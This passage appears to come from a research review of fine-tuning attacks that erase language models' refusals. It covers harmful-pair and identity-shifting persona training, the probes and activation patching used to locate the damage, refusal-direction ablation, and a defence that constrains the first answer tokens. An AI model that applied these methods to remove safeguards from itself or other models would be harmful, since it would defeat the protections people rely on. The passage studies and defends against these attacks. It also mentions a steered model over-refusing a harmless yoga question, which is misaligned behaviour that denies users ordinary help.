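| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.07 | 4.59 |

These results conflict with *Safety at One Shot* and with Yoon and colleagues, who reached identity-shifting success rates of 84.5 and 64.00 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The dataset may be part of the reason. A safety classifier flagged 5.0 per cent of the identity-shifting examples that Wang and colleagues used, so their set must have been larger than the original ten, of which 5.0 per cent would be half an example. They may also have tested the models without the persona's system prompt. If so, the low scores would suggest that the prompt works partly as a trigger, contrary to what Leong and colleagues found on Llama-2.

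Wang and colleagues argue that the damage depends on how strongly training reverses refusals the model would have given, whether or not the requests are harmful. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98 per cent of the requests in the harmful dataset but only 8 per cent of those in the identity-shifting one. This difference fits the gap between the two datasets in their experiment. Their argument is harder to reconcile with the damage from the list requests, since a model has little reason to refuse an ordinary one.

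## Measurements inside one model: how the two attacks differ

Two attacked models can give equally harmful answers for different internal reasons, and success rates don't measure those reasons. In May 2024, Leong and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University looked for such differences by applying both attacks to Llama-2-7B-Chat and measuring the internal changes. They chose this model because its extensive safety training made its refusals unusually reliable for an open model.

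Each attack used ten examples. The team picked model versions saved during training that had similar harmfulness scores, about 4.5 out of 5, up from nearly 1 before the attacks. About 75 per cent of the answers scored 5. If the scores had not been similar, an internal difference might only mean that one attack had gone further than the other. The team also left out the system prompts when measuring the models' internals, so the persona's instructions can't explain the results for the identity-shifted model.

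Leong and colleagues divide a refusal into three stages. The model must first detect that a request is harmful and turn this into a signal to refuse. It must then begin its answer with a refusal, and finally complete the answer without adding harmful content. An attack could break any of these stages.

### Layers, hidden states and logits

Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers. It represents each token of its input as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which every layer updates. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two parts of a layer that do the updating. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there:

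xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the token's hidden state after layer *l*, aₗ is the output of the attention block and mₗ is the output of the feed-forward block.

After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the final input token to predict the first token of its answer. It multiplies this hidden state by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A token with logit z has probability eᶻ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

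### Tracing harm through the aligned model

Leong and colleagues first used activation patching to find where in the original model a harmful word leads to a refusal. This technique copies part of the model's internal activity from one prompt to another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first saves the model's internal activity on one prompt, the second uses a slightly different prompt, and the third repeats the second with one saved piece pasted in. If the output moves back towards that of the first run, the pasted piece carried information that affects the output.

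The team wrote 55 harmful requests and made a harmless version of each by changing as few words as possible, such as replacing a bomb with a pie. They copied hidden states from the harmful version into the harmless one, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much this restored the model's preference for starting with "Sorry" over "Sure".

At about layer 10, the information about harm moved from the harmful words to the first of the template tokens that close the user's turn. By about layer 14 it had reached the last tokens of the input, and later layers turned it into a signal to refuse. A follow-up by the same first author, *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found that many aligned models rely heavily on the template tokens for safety decisions, which suggests that this route is not unique to Llama-2.

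Zhang and Nanda warn that different patching methods can point to different parts of a model. They recommend swapping words instead of adding random noise, and measuring differences between logits instead of probabilities. Leong and colleagues did both, but the formula in their 2024 paper differs from the standard one. Although it is supposed to give a value between 0 and 1, it would not generally give 0 when nothing has been patched. This may be a misprint, and it matters little for tracing the broad path from the harmful words to the end of the input.

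### Recognising harm

To compare the attacked models, the team used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. They fitted one for each layer of the aligned model, at the last token of the input, by averaging the hidden states for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

d = mean(x, harmful requests) − mean(x, harmless requests)

The result, *d*, is the harmfulness direction for that layer. A request's score depends on the dot product *d* · *x*, which measures how far the request's hidden state, *x*, lies along this direction. The team then applied the probes unchanged to the attacked models to test whether they still represent harmfulness in the same way as the aligned model.

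The team used 110 harmful requests it had written and 110 harmless ones from Alpaca. It fitted the probes on half of these requests and tested them on the other half. A second test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and harmless requests from Dolly.

In the aligned model, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests well from about layer 14 to the end. The results for the identity-shifted model were very similar. In the pure-bad model, the probes also worked well at first, but their accuracy dropped sharply after layer 19. Leong and colleagues conclude that the pure-bad attack disrupts the signal in the upper layers but identity-shifting does not.

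The difference makes sense given the training data. Each pure-bad update directly changes how the model processes harmful requests. The identity-shifting examples are harmless, so training on them is unlikely to affect how the model processes harmful requests more than how it processes others.

It is less clear what happened after layer 19. The upper layers of the pure-bad model may cancel the signal from lower layers. But each layer has its own probe, so the upper layers may instead still represent information about harm, but in a different form that their probes don't detect. Fitting new probes to the pure-bad model would help distinguish these explanations.

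Leong and colleagues measured probe accuracy with both AUC and F1. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. F1 depends on a fixed cut-off and falls if the probe misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. If training lowered every score by the same amount, F1 could fall sharply while AUC stayed the same. Later work suggests that this distinction matters. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that frozen probes still largely ranked harmful requests above harmless ones after harmful fine-tuning, even where their cut-offs had failed.

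The probes in layers 14 to 16 stayed accurate after both attacks. Leong and colleagues also suggest that a provider could use them to detect harmful requests to a fine-tuned model without running a separate safety classifier. That could work for a hosted model, but an attacker who has the weights could leave the detector out.

### A shift at right angles to harm

If the identity-shifted model still represents harm in the same way, the attack must have changed something else. Leong and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the model's hidden states, using the straight-line distance between the attacked and aligned models' vectors for the same requests. The pure-bad attack moved the hidden states of harmful requests much further than those of harmless ones. Identity-shifting moved both by about the same amount, roughly as far as the pure-bad attack moved the harmless ones. From this,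 they infer that identity-shifting moves hidden states at right angles to the harmfulness direction.

A map gives a rough picture of the claim. Suppose that a request's latitude shows how harmful it looks to the probe. Moving every request 50 kilometres east changes its position but leaves its latitude the same. In terms of the vectors, if training adds a shift *s* to a hidden state, then

d · (x + s) = d · x + d · s

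The last term is zero when *s* is at right angles to *d*, so the probe's score doesn't change.

The distances can't establish this alone, because they don't include direction. Shifting every request equally far in any one direction would produce the same distances and keep harmful and harmless requests just as far apart. The probe results are better evidence. A large shift along *d* would have pushed many requests across the cut-off and lowered F1, but the identity-shifted model's results stayed close to the aligned model's. Still, the team did not measure the angle, which they could have calculated from the hidden states they already had.

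A right angle is also not very surprising, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random are typically within about one degree of perpendicular. Real hidden states are not random, but many changes unrelated to harm would probably also be roughly perpendicular to *d*. The right angle therefore shows what identity-shifting left alone, but little about what it changed.

### Starting the refusal

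The team next gave the models 210 harmful requests and recorded the 30 tokens with the highest logits for the first token of each answer. For each attack, they kept the tokens that came up most often and compared their average logits before and after training. The table shows some of the largest changes and some tokens that both attacks affected. A dash means the paper doesn't list the token among those shifted by that attack.

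| First token of the answer | Change under pure-bad | Change under identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|
| I | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| Sorry | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| My | −9.6 | −4.5 |
| As | −7.4 | −4.8 |
| Unfortunately | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| Here | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| To | +2.3 | +4.2 |
| 1 | +12.9 | – |
| Of | – | +8.6 |
| Ful | – | +9.1 |

On average, the logits of the listed refusal openings fell by 7.0 under the pure-bad attack and by 3.9 under identity-shifting, while those of the compliant openings rose by about 4 under both. The refusal averages understate the difference between the attacks because the pure-bad average covers eleven tokens and the identity-shifting average covers eight. For the eight tokens in both lists, the average fall was 8.0 under pure-bad and 3.9 under identity-shifting.

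The tokens whose probability rose most seem to reflect the style of the training data. Under the pure-bad attack, "1", "One" and "First" became more likely, which fits answers written as numbered lists. "Of" and "Ful" look like the beginnings of agreeable phrases such as "Of course", similar to the fixed opening in the identity-shifting data.

A change in a logit is easier to understand as a change in odds. The odds of token A against token B are the ratio of their probabilities, and the sum in the softmax formula cancels out:

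p(A) / p(B) = e^(z(A) − z(B))

If the logit of "Sorry" falls by 3.9 and the other logits stay fixed, its odds against any other token fall roughly fifty-fold (e^(−3.9) ≈ 0.02). A fall of 7.0 reduces the odds about 1,100-fold.

Suppose a model has only two possible openings and picks the refusal 99 per cent of the time, so the odds of a refusal are 99 to 1. If the refusal's logit falls by 3.9, the odds become about 2 to 1, and the model still refuses two times out of three. If the compliant opening's logit also rises by 3.9, the chance of a refusal drops to about 4 per cent. If instead the refusal's logit falls by 7.0 and the compliant opening's logit stays the same, the chance is about 8 per cent.

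In this example, identity-shifting depends on making compliance more likely, whereas the pure-bad attack could remove most refusals just by making them less likely. A real model has thousands of possible openings, and the averages hide large differences between them. The sample refusals in the paper all begin with "I". Under identity-shifting, the logit of "I" fell by 6.6 and that of "Of" rose by 8.6, so the odds of "Of" relative to "I" increased by a factor of about four million.

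### The components behind the change in openings

To find which parts of the model produce these shifts, researchers can apply the model's final step to one block's output alone and see which tokens that output makes more likely. This is possible because each block adds its output to the hidden state. The technique is called the logit lens.

In both attacked models, the feed-forward block in the last layer contributed most to the change. It promoted the compliant openings much more strongly than before, but its effect on the refusal openings changed little. Attention blocks after layer 23 also promoted compliant openings more strongly under both attacks. Leong and colleagues argue that these late additions overwhelm the refusal signal from lower layers. If they are right, defences that push a model's middle layers towards refusal may not work well on an attacked model.

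The two attacks differed mainly in their effect on the feed-forward blocks before the last layer. In the pure-bad model, the blocks in roughly layers 18 to 23 supported refusal openings less than they did in the aligned model. Identity-shifting barely changed this support. These layers overlap with those where the probes began to fail on the pure-bad model, so Leong and colleagues infer that the pure-bad attack blocks the refusal signal by suppressing the output of these blocks.

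That is plausible, but the logit lens gives only weak evidence for it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the method fails to give plausible predictions for some models. Even when it seems to work, its results can be hard to interpret because layers may represent the same feature differently. This is a bigger problem for layers 18 to 23 than for the last layer, whose output goes straight into the final step.

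The paper's definition of the logit lens causes another difficulty. The final step includes a normalisation that rescales a vector to a standard size. Applying it to each block's output separately removes differences in the size of the vectors that blocks add. If the team used the method as defined, a block with little influence could look important.

The results also do not fully explain identity-shifting. Refusal openings lost 3.9 points on average, although the feed-forward blocks' contribution to them hardly changed. The attention blocks may have caused the drop. Alternatively, the large additions favouring compliance in the late layers may have lengthened the whole vector, so that the final normalisation shrank everything else.

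The team used patching only to trace harm in the aligned model, so their explanation of the pure-bad attack is based on two changes that occur in about the same place. A more direct test would have been to patch the aligned model's feed-forward outputs for layers 18 to 23 into the pure-bad model and check whether it started refusing again.

### Finishing the refusal

An attacked model might still be able to refuse if its answer started with the first few words of a refusal. To test this, Leong and colleagues had the aligned model write five refusals for each harmful request, cut them off at various lengths, and had the attacked models continue from there. They then used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to check whether the completed answers contained unsafe content.

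The team counted each model's unsafe answers with and without a refusal already written, and reported the first count as a percentage of the second. A model that gave 40 unsafe answers with the refusal and 80 without it would have a rate of 50 per cent. This allows a fair comparison between models that start from different levels of harmfulness.

The rate stayed at around 50 per cent even when answers were started with up to 50 tokens of refusal, usually a sentence or two. The attacked models often continued from the supplied apology into harmful content. If the attacks had changed only how the models open their answers, supplying a refusal should have made nearly all the answers safe. This result complicates theories that explain the attacks mainly through an answer's first few words.

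The identity-shifted model generally did worse than the pure-bad one after the start of an answer. This is surprising, because identity-shifting had left the harm signal intact and had reduced refusal openings much less. The experiment doesn't explain why, but the identity-shifting examples may teach the model to carry out the task whatever introduction comes before it, since half of them pair a fixed opening with a completed request.

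The size of this effect is uncertain. According to the paper's introduction, the identity-shifted model almost always goes on to produce harmful content, regardless of the refusal that comes first. That claim is too strong for a rate of around 50 per cent, so it holds only if the identity-shifted model's own rate was well above that figure.

Adding Llama-2's default safety prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, helped both models to complete refusals, but only slightly.

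### How far the results generalise

All these measurements come from one seven-billion-parameter model. Leong and colleagues acknowledge this and present the work as a case study. Other models differ in their number of layers, templates and safety training, so there is no reason to expect a drop at layer 19 in particular. The broader finding, that training on harmful requests disturbs the model's processing of such requests more than training on harmless ones does, is more likely to hold in other models.

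The study also used only one dataset for each attack, and ten examples can easily share features unrelated to the type of attack. The harmful answers all came from a single model without safety training, whose tendency to write lists may explain the large rise in "1". These ten pairs also did more damage than the ten that Qi and colleagues used on the same model. A different set of harmful pairs might therefore produce a different pattern inside the model.

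The experiment also had no benign control. Fine-tuning the model on ten ordinary examples would have shown which changes come from almost any short training run. The shift that identity-shifting caused for both kinds of request might be one of them, especially since the pure-bad attack moved harmless requests about as far.

Because the probes were fitted and read only at the last token of the input, their results are hard to interpret. An aligned model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so a probe fitted there could be detecting either harm or the model's upcoming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that hidden states at the end of the full input cluster by whether the model refuses the request, while those at the end of the user's request, before the closing template tokens, cluster by whether the request is harmful.

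On that account, the pure-bad model may still register harm well at the end of the request, and the drop after layer 19 may only reflect its loss of refusals. But this doesn't explain the results for the identity-shifted model, which gave equally harmful answers even though the probes at the same position worked about as well as before the attack. If the probes were only detecting whether the model was about to refuse, they should have failed on the identity-shifted model too. The two attacks do seem to have changed the original model in different ways, even if "recognising harm" is the wrong name for what the pure-bad attack disrupted.

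## What later measurements found still intact after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model that answers a harmful request may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a developer would then have to teach it the distinction again. Or it may still make the distinction but no longer refuse the harmful requests. In that case, the developer would only have to train it to refuse them again.

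Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the second account, for harmful as well as benign training data. But they rely largely on probes, which can detect information in a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use it.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a single direction in the hidden states that controls refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones, at every layer and every template token after the request. From the resulting directions, they chose the one that best controlled refusals on other requests.

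They then removed this direction from the model's hidden states as it ran. If *r* is the direction scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

x′ = x − r(r · x)

which leaves everything in *x* except the part that lies along *r*. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and with the direction removed they answered many of them. Adding the direction to the hidden states had the opposite effect. One model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

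Leong and colleagues used almost the same subtraction to get what they called a harmfulness direction, so the calculation alone isn't enough to tell which name is right.

A single direction also explains only part of how models refuse. When Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights, the model answered 79.9 per cent of harmful test requests without a system prompt but 22.6 per cent with Llama-2's default one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks the model can't do and of unclear instructions. Each kind has its own direction, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses.

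### Harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that hidden states track harm at the last token of the user's request and refusal at the last template token. To tell the two apart, the paper takes a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. The agreeable answer thus meant that the request was harmful. When they steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at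 "No". The harmfulness direction seems to affect the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly affects how it replies.

The paper also reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. The pure-bad attack uses the same kind of training, so this is fairly direct evidence that a model attacked this way can still encode harmfulness at the end of the request. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and finds that jailbreak prompts suppress both before the answer begins.

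### Ranking, threshold and separation

Probe results depend on what researchers use the probe to test. Suppose a probe fitted on an aligned model flags any request that scores above 4.5 as harmful. The first row below shows its scores for four harmless and four harmful requests, and the other rows show two ways fine-tuning could change them.

| Case | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Separation kept |
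|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Every score falls by 5 | −5, −4, −3, −2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Only harmful scores fall | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 7, 7 | 16 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 0.56 |

The AUC, which measures ranking, is 1 in all three cases because every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one. The old threshold fails completely in the second case and half the time in the third. Separation is the distance between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, given as a share of the aligned model's value. It falls only in the third case, where the harmful requests' scores have moved closer to the harmless ones and further from each other.

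Researchers could therefore conclude that nothing had changed if they measured only the AUC, or that the model no longer detects harm if they measured only accuracy at the old threshold.

### After training on harmful pairs

Lee and colleagues attacked six aligned models from four families with LoRA, using 5 to 100 harmful pairs. At 100 pairs, the models refused at most 6 per cent of harmful requests, down from at least 91 per cent before the attack. They fitted probes on the aligned models at the last input token, at four depths, and applied them unchanged to the attacked models.

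On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC after the attacks was between 0.892 and 0.997. Across all six models at 100 pairs, it was between 0.750 and 0.995. The threshold did much worse, with an accuracy of 60 per cent or less in 49 of 72 measurements on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, where guessing gets 50 per cent. It was less accurate when the scores had moved further.

These AUCs are somewhat inflated, because the team tested the attacked models on the same requests it had used to fit the probes. With new requests, the AUCs on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.824 to 0.942. A simple classifier that used only the words of each request, and no hidden states, reached 0.813, barely below the lowest probe score.

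The team also fitted new probes on three of the base models, which had no alignment training. These probes separated harmful from harmless requests with AUCs between 0.907 and 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. Most of this ability therefore comes from pretraining, and alignment adds only a little, so the ranking could survive even if a model lost all its safety training.

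The team also tried to repair the attacked models by adding the refusal direction back to their hidden states. The best attempt on Llama-3.1-8B raised refusals to 37 per cent, compared with 92 per cent before the attack. An attempt on Qwen2.5-14B raised them to 98 per cent, but the model then refused 66 per cent of plainly harmless requests. At least in these models, the attack did more than weaken the refusal direction.

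### The refusal directions after ten harmful examples

*RefusalGuard* measures how the refusal directions change when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is trained on ten harmful examples. The team took a small set of directions from the aligned model, four in the detailed results, and tracked how much of each harmful request's hidden state lay along them. They trained one version with LoRA and one with representation fine-tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns small edits to the hidden states. The refusal directions weakened and shifted in both versions.

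| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of hidden states with the original refusal directions | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Strength along those directions, relative to the start | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Drift of the directions themselves (0 = none, 1 = no overlap) | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% |

These figures probably come from representation fine-tuning, because the final values match the paper's layer-16 results for that method. LoRA training on ten harmful examples did more damage, with success rates between 69 and 75 per cent.

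The alignment figure is the length of the hidden state's component along the refusal directions, divided by the hidden state's total length. At a value of 0.91, four of the 4,096 directions hold 83 per cent of the squared length. That is a lot for refusal alone, so the directions may also capture something that all prompts share. The measurements cover only harmful requests, so they can't show whether harmless ones moved in the same way or whether the model still told the two apart.

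The same paper gives indirect evidence on whether the models still recognised harm, because it scores whether their answers show awareness that a request is harmful or inappropriate. After the LoRA attack, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 25 to 31 per cent of requests, but its awareness score was about 0.89. On AdvBench, 67 per cent of its answers got the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. If the awareness score is a share of answers, at least 56 per cent of them both showed awareness and were severely harmful. The model may have complied but added warnings, which would be consistent with it still recognising harm but no longer refusing because of it.

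### After benign fine-tuning

The largest of these studies, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used no harmful training data. The team fine-tuned eight chat models from five families on ordinary instructions, code, school maths and medical questions, producing 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The instruction and code datasets caused most of these increases. Maths and medical data had little effect, except that maths weakened refusals in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

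The team applied frozen probes at the last token of the request and at the last template token. At the end of the request, almost nothing changed. In every fine-tuned model, including a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7 per cent of harmful requests, the AUC was at least 0.9987 and the separation was between 0.97 and 1.13 times the original.

At the last template token, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, compared with 0.87 for the rest. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side while harmless ones stayed where they were, as in the third row of the numerical example. The old threshold missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests but never flagged a harmless one. The ranking was also largely intact here, with an AUC of at least 0.981.

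Models that lost more of their refusals generally lost more of the separation too. Across the 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful answers and the remaining separation was −0.87, where −1 would mean that a larger rise always came with less remaining separation. The pattern also held for individual requests. On a scale where the aligned model's average harmless request is at 0 and its average harmful request is at 1, the median position was 0.39 for harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered and 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

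The correlation doesn't show that the drift causes the loss of refusals. A model computes the first token of its answer at the last template token, so its activations there should differ when it is about to comply. Some of the change is also unrelated to harm, since a control probe for the length of the request kept only 0.58 of its separation in the models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others. But the timing suggests that the drift may contribute. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, separation had fallen to a median of 0.50 after an eighth of the training, when harmful answers had risen by only 9 of an eventual 22 points.

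The probes' near-perfect scores at the end of the request partly reflect the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new sources, the aligned models' AUCs were only 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary harmless requests, and the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.84 of the separation. At the old threshold, the aligned models' probes flagged 27 to 51 per cent of the new harmful requests. The signal at the end of the request survives benign fine-tuning well, but even before fine-tuning it detected harm less reliably than the main results suggest.

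### Does pure-bad training still block the harm signal?

Leong and colleagues concluded from experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat that the pure-bad attack blocks the harm signal in the upper layers, because their frozen probes lost accuracy after layer 19 of 32. The results from benign fine-tuning can't confirm or refute this because the training data was different. The evidence from harmful fine-tuning supports part of the claim and qualifies the rest.

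*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness signal at the end of the request survives harmful training. If so, the drop after layer 19 probably reflects the loss of refusals, not a failure to recognise harm.

The weakening in the upper layers recurs in newer models, though less abruptly. Lee and colleagues reset the threshold of each frozen probe using only harmless requests. With these thresholds, accuracy on the attacked Llama-3.1-8B was 81 to 89 per cent at layer 9 but 72 to 74 per cent at layer 24. On the attacked OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 96 or 97 per cent to between 63 and 70 per cent over the same layers. Probes fitted on the aligned versions ranked requests about equally well at both depths, so the decline seems to come from the attack.

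The location of the damage is harder to reconcile with the earlier account. The team used a form of activation patching, replacing the attacked model's hidden states at one layer with the aligned model's, for the prompt and every token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching layer 12 restored refusals to at most 5 per cent of harmful requests. Patching layer 15 restored them to between 77 and 91 per cent, even though all the layers above it were still the attacked model's. Hidden states from a harmless prompt did not have this effect.

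The upper layers of this attacked model could therefore still turn an intact signal into a refusal. The decisive changes seem to lie between layers 12 and 15, close to the depth at which Leong and colleagues saw information about harm reach the last tokens in the aligned Llama-2. Pure-bad training may disrupt the transfer of that information more than it suppresses the refusal that the upper layers produce from it. This comparison is tentative because it combines measurements from two different models.

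The depth of the transition also varies between models. It came about halfway up in four of the six, but about 65 per cent of the way up in Qwen2.5-14B and 81 per cent in Yi-1.5-9B. Layer 19 of 32 falls within this range. When the team prevented training from changing the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the attack still removed nearly all refusals, and the transition moved up to layers 27 and 28. Training can therefore block refusals in the upper layers, although it did so lower down when it could change the whole model.

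These results only partly support the earlier claim. Pure-bad training weakens the signal near the start of the answer, often more in the upper layers. But the signal still ranks most requests correctly, so "blocks" is too strong, and the upper layers are not always responsible for the weakening. Lee and colleagues did not run their probes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the sharp drop in that model could still be real.

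### The missing measurements on identity-shifted models

None of these studies includes an identity-shifted model, so the evidence on what that attack leaves intact still comes from the one model that Leong and colleagues trained on ten examples. That evidence is hard to reconcile with the results for benign fine-tuning.

The identity-shifting attack uses harmless examples, as benign fine-tuning does, but measurements at the last template token differed between the two. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, the fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered between 53.5 and 84.4 per cent of harmful requests and kept only about a quarter of the separation at that token. The identity-shifted Llama-2 was about as harmful, with roughly 75 per cent of its answers scoring 5, but the probes at the same position worked almost as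 well as before the attack.

The mismatch is clearest in the F1 score, which Leong and colleagues also used. A probe that misses 39 per cent of harmful requests and flags no harmless ones has an F1 of about 0.76. A drop that large from a nearly perfect score would have been obvious in their results.

The difference may come from the models or from how the two teams fitted their probes. If it is real, identity-shifting would leave the refusal signal mostly in place at the last template token and override it with a stronger push towards an agreeable opening. Applying frozen probes at both token positions to identity-shifted and benignly fine-tuned versions of the same model would help decide between these explanations.

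## Whether the new identity or the opening words do the work

The 2023 experiments did not show whether identity-shifting works through its obedient persona, its fixed, agreeable opening, or both. The persona could work by teaching the model to be a different kind of character and act accordingly. The opening could work because refusals depend on the first few words of an answer, so training that replaces those words removes the refusals.

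### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* makes the main case for the opening-words account. It argues that alignment training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest close to what an unaligned model would write. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases.

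The researchers also tried starting the response with a refusal phrase on base models, which have had no alignment training. The base Llama-2-7B model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of requests without such a phrase, and to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent with one, depending on the phrase. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, because text that starts as a refusal usually ends as one. Alignment training could therefore look successful even if it taught a model little more than how to start refusing.

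The researchers compared the aligned and unaligned models' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. The aligned model gave almost no harmful answers by itself, but 42.1 per cent of its answers were harmful when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 per cent when they supplied 40.

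### Why training changes the opening most

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the first token of a compliant answer and 0.5 to a typical later token. The loss is −ln 0.001 = 6.9 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) on the first token and 0.7 nats on the later one, so the first token affects the update much more than a typical later token does.

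The loss somewhat overstates the difference between the first token and the later one. The gradient that raises a token's own logit has size 1 − p, which is about 1.0 for the first token and 0.5 for the later one. But the gradients on the first tokens also add up across examples, because every harmful pair makes the same few refusal openings less likely. Gradients on later tokens vary more with the subject of the answer.

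Measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat are consistent with this explanation. With the 100 harmful pairs of the pure-bad attack, the loss and the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, were much larger for the first few tokens of the answer. The model's predictions also changed most at the start of the answer. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

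Two harmless datasets showed a similar pattern. Training on database queries raised the success rate to 13.6 per cent within ten updates, but only to 14.9 per cent after more than 600. The aligned model usually opens ordinary answers with a pleasantry, whereas these datasets go straight to the answer, so the first tokens again produce large gradients. The paper suggests that the resulting updates disturb refusal openings as a side effect. That would explain how harmless data can weaken refusals, but the token-by-token measurements don't include the identity-shifting data.

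### Protecting the first five tokens

If the opening-words account is right, keeping the first tokens close to their original probabilities should stop both attacks. The researchers tested this by changing the training loss. With p₀ for the aligned model's probability of a target token, p for the current model's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss for one answer is

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(pₜ/p₀ₜ))

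Here βₜ sets how strongly the loss limits change at position *t*. The gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight, 2σ(−βₜ log(pₜ/p₀ₜ)), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. When a token has become 7.4 times as probable, the weight is 0.04 if βₜ is 2 and 0.90 if βₜ is 0.1. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

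They also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. The constrained loss starts with the same gradient as the ordinary one, so a few large early steps could break the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect. The table gives success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Training method | Pure-bad | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 88.9% | 79.5% |
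| Ordinary loss with warm-up | 89.4% | 44.8% |
| Early tokens protected, no warm-up | 29.1% | 69.6% |
| Early tokens protected, with warm-up | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| All tokens weakly protected (β = 0.1) | 86.2% | 41.6% |
| All tokens strongly protected (β = 2) | 0.5% | 3.4% |

Protecting the early tokens with a warm-up nearly defeated both attacks. It also worked on Gemma-1.1-7B, where attack success rates fell to 1.9 per cent for pure-bad and 9.1 per cent for identity-shifting. Strongly protecting every token was safer still, but the model then learned less from ordinary data. The loss was small for database queries, larger for dialogue summaries and severe for school maths, where accuracy after training was 2.1 per cent, compared with 37.4 per cent when only the early tokens had strong protection.

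The warm-up matters much more for identity-shifting. By itself it nearly halved that attack's success rate but did nothing against pure-bad training, while the constraint without a warm-up barely weakened identity-shifting. The drop from 44.8 to 8.1 per cent is therefore a fair estimate of what the constraint adds. The warm-up may matter more for identity-shifting because harmless examples affect responses to harmful requests only as a side effect of large early updates, whereas harmful pairs train the unwanted behaviour directly and so produce it even when early updates are small.

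These results suggest that the opening words matter more than the persona, though they don't fully separate the two effects. The fixed opening starts with words of agreement and then names the persona, so much of the persona text probably falls after the fifth token, where the constraint is weak. The model could learn that text almost freely, yet it still refused nearly as often as before. But if the model never starts with the words of agreement, it may never reach the part of the answer where the persona would appear.

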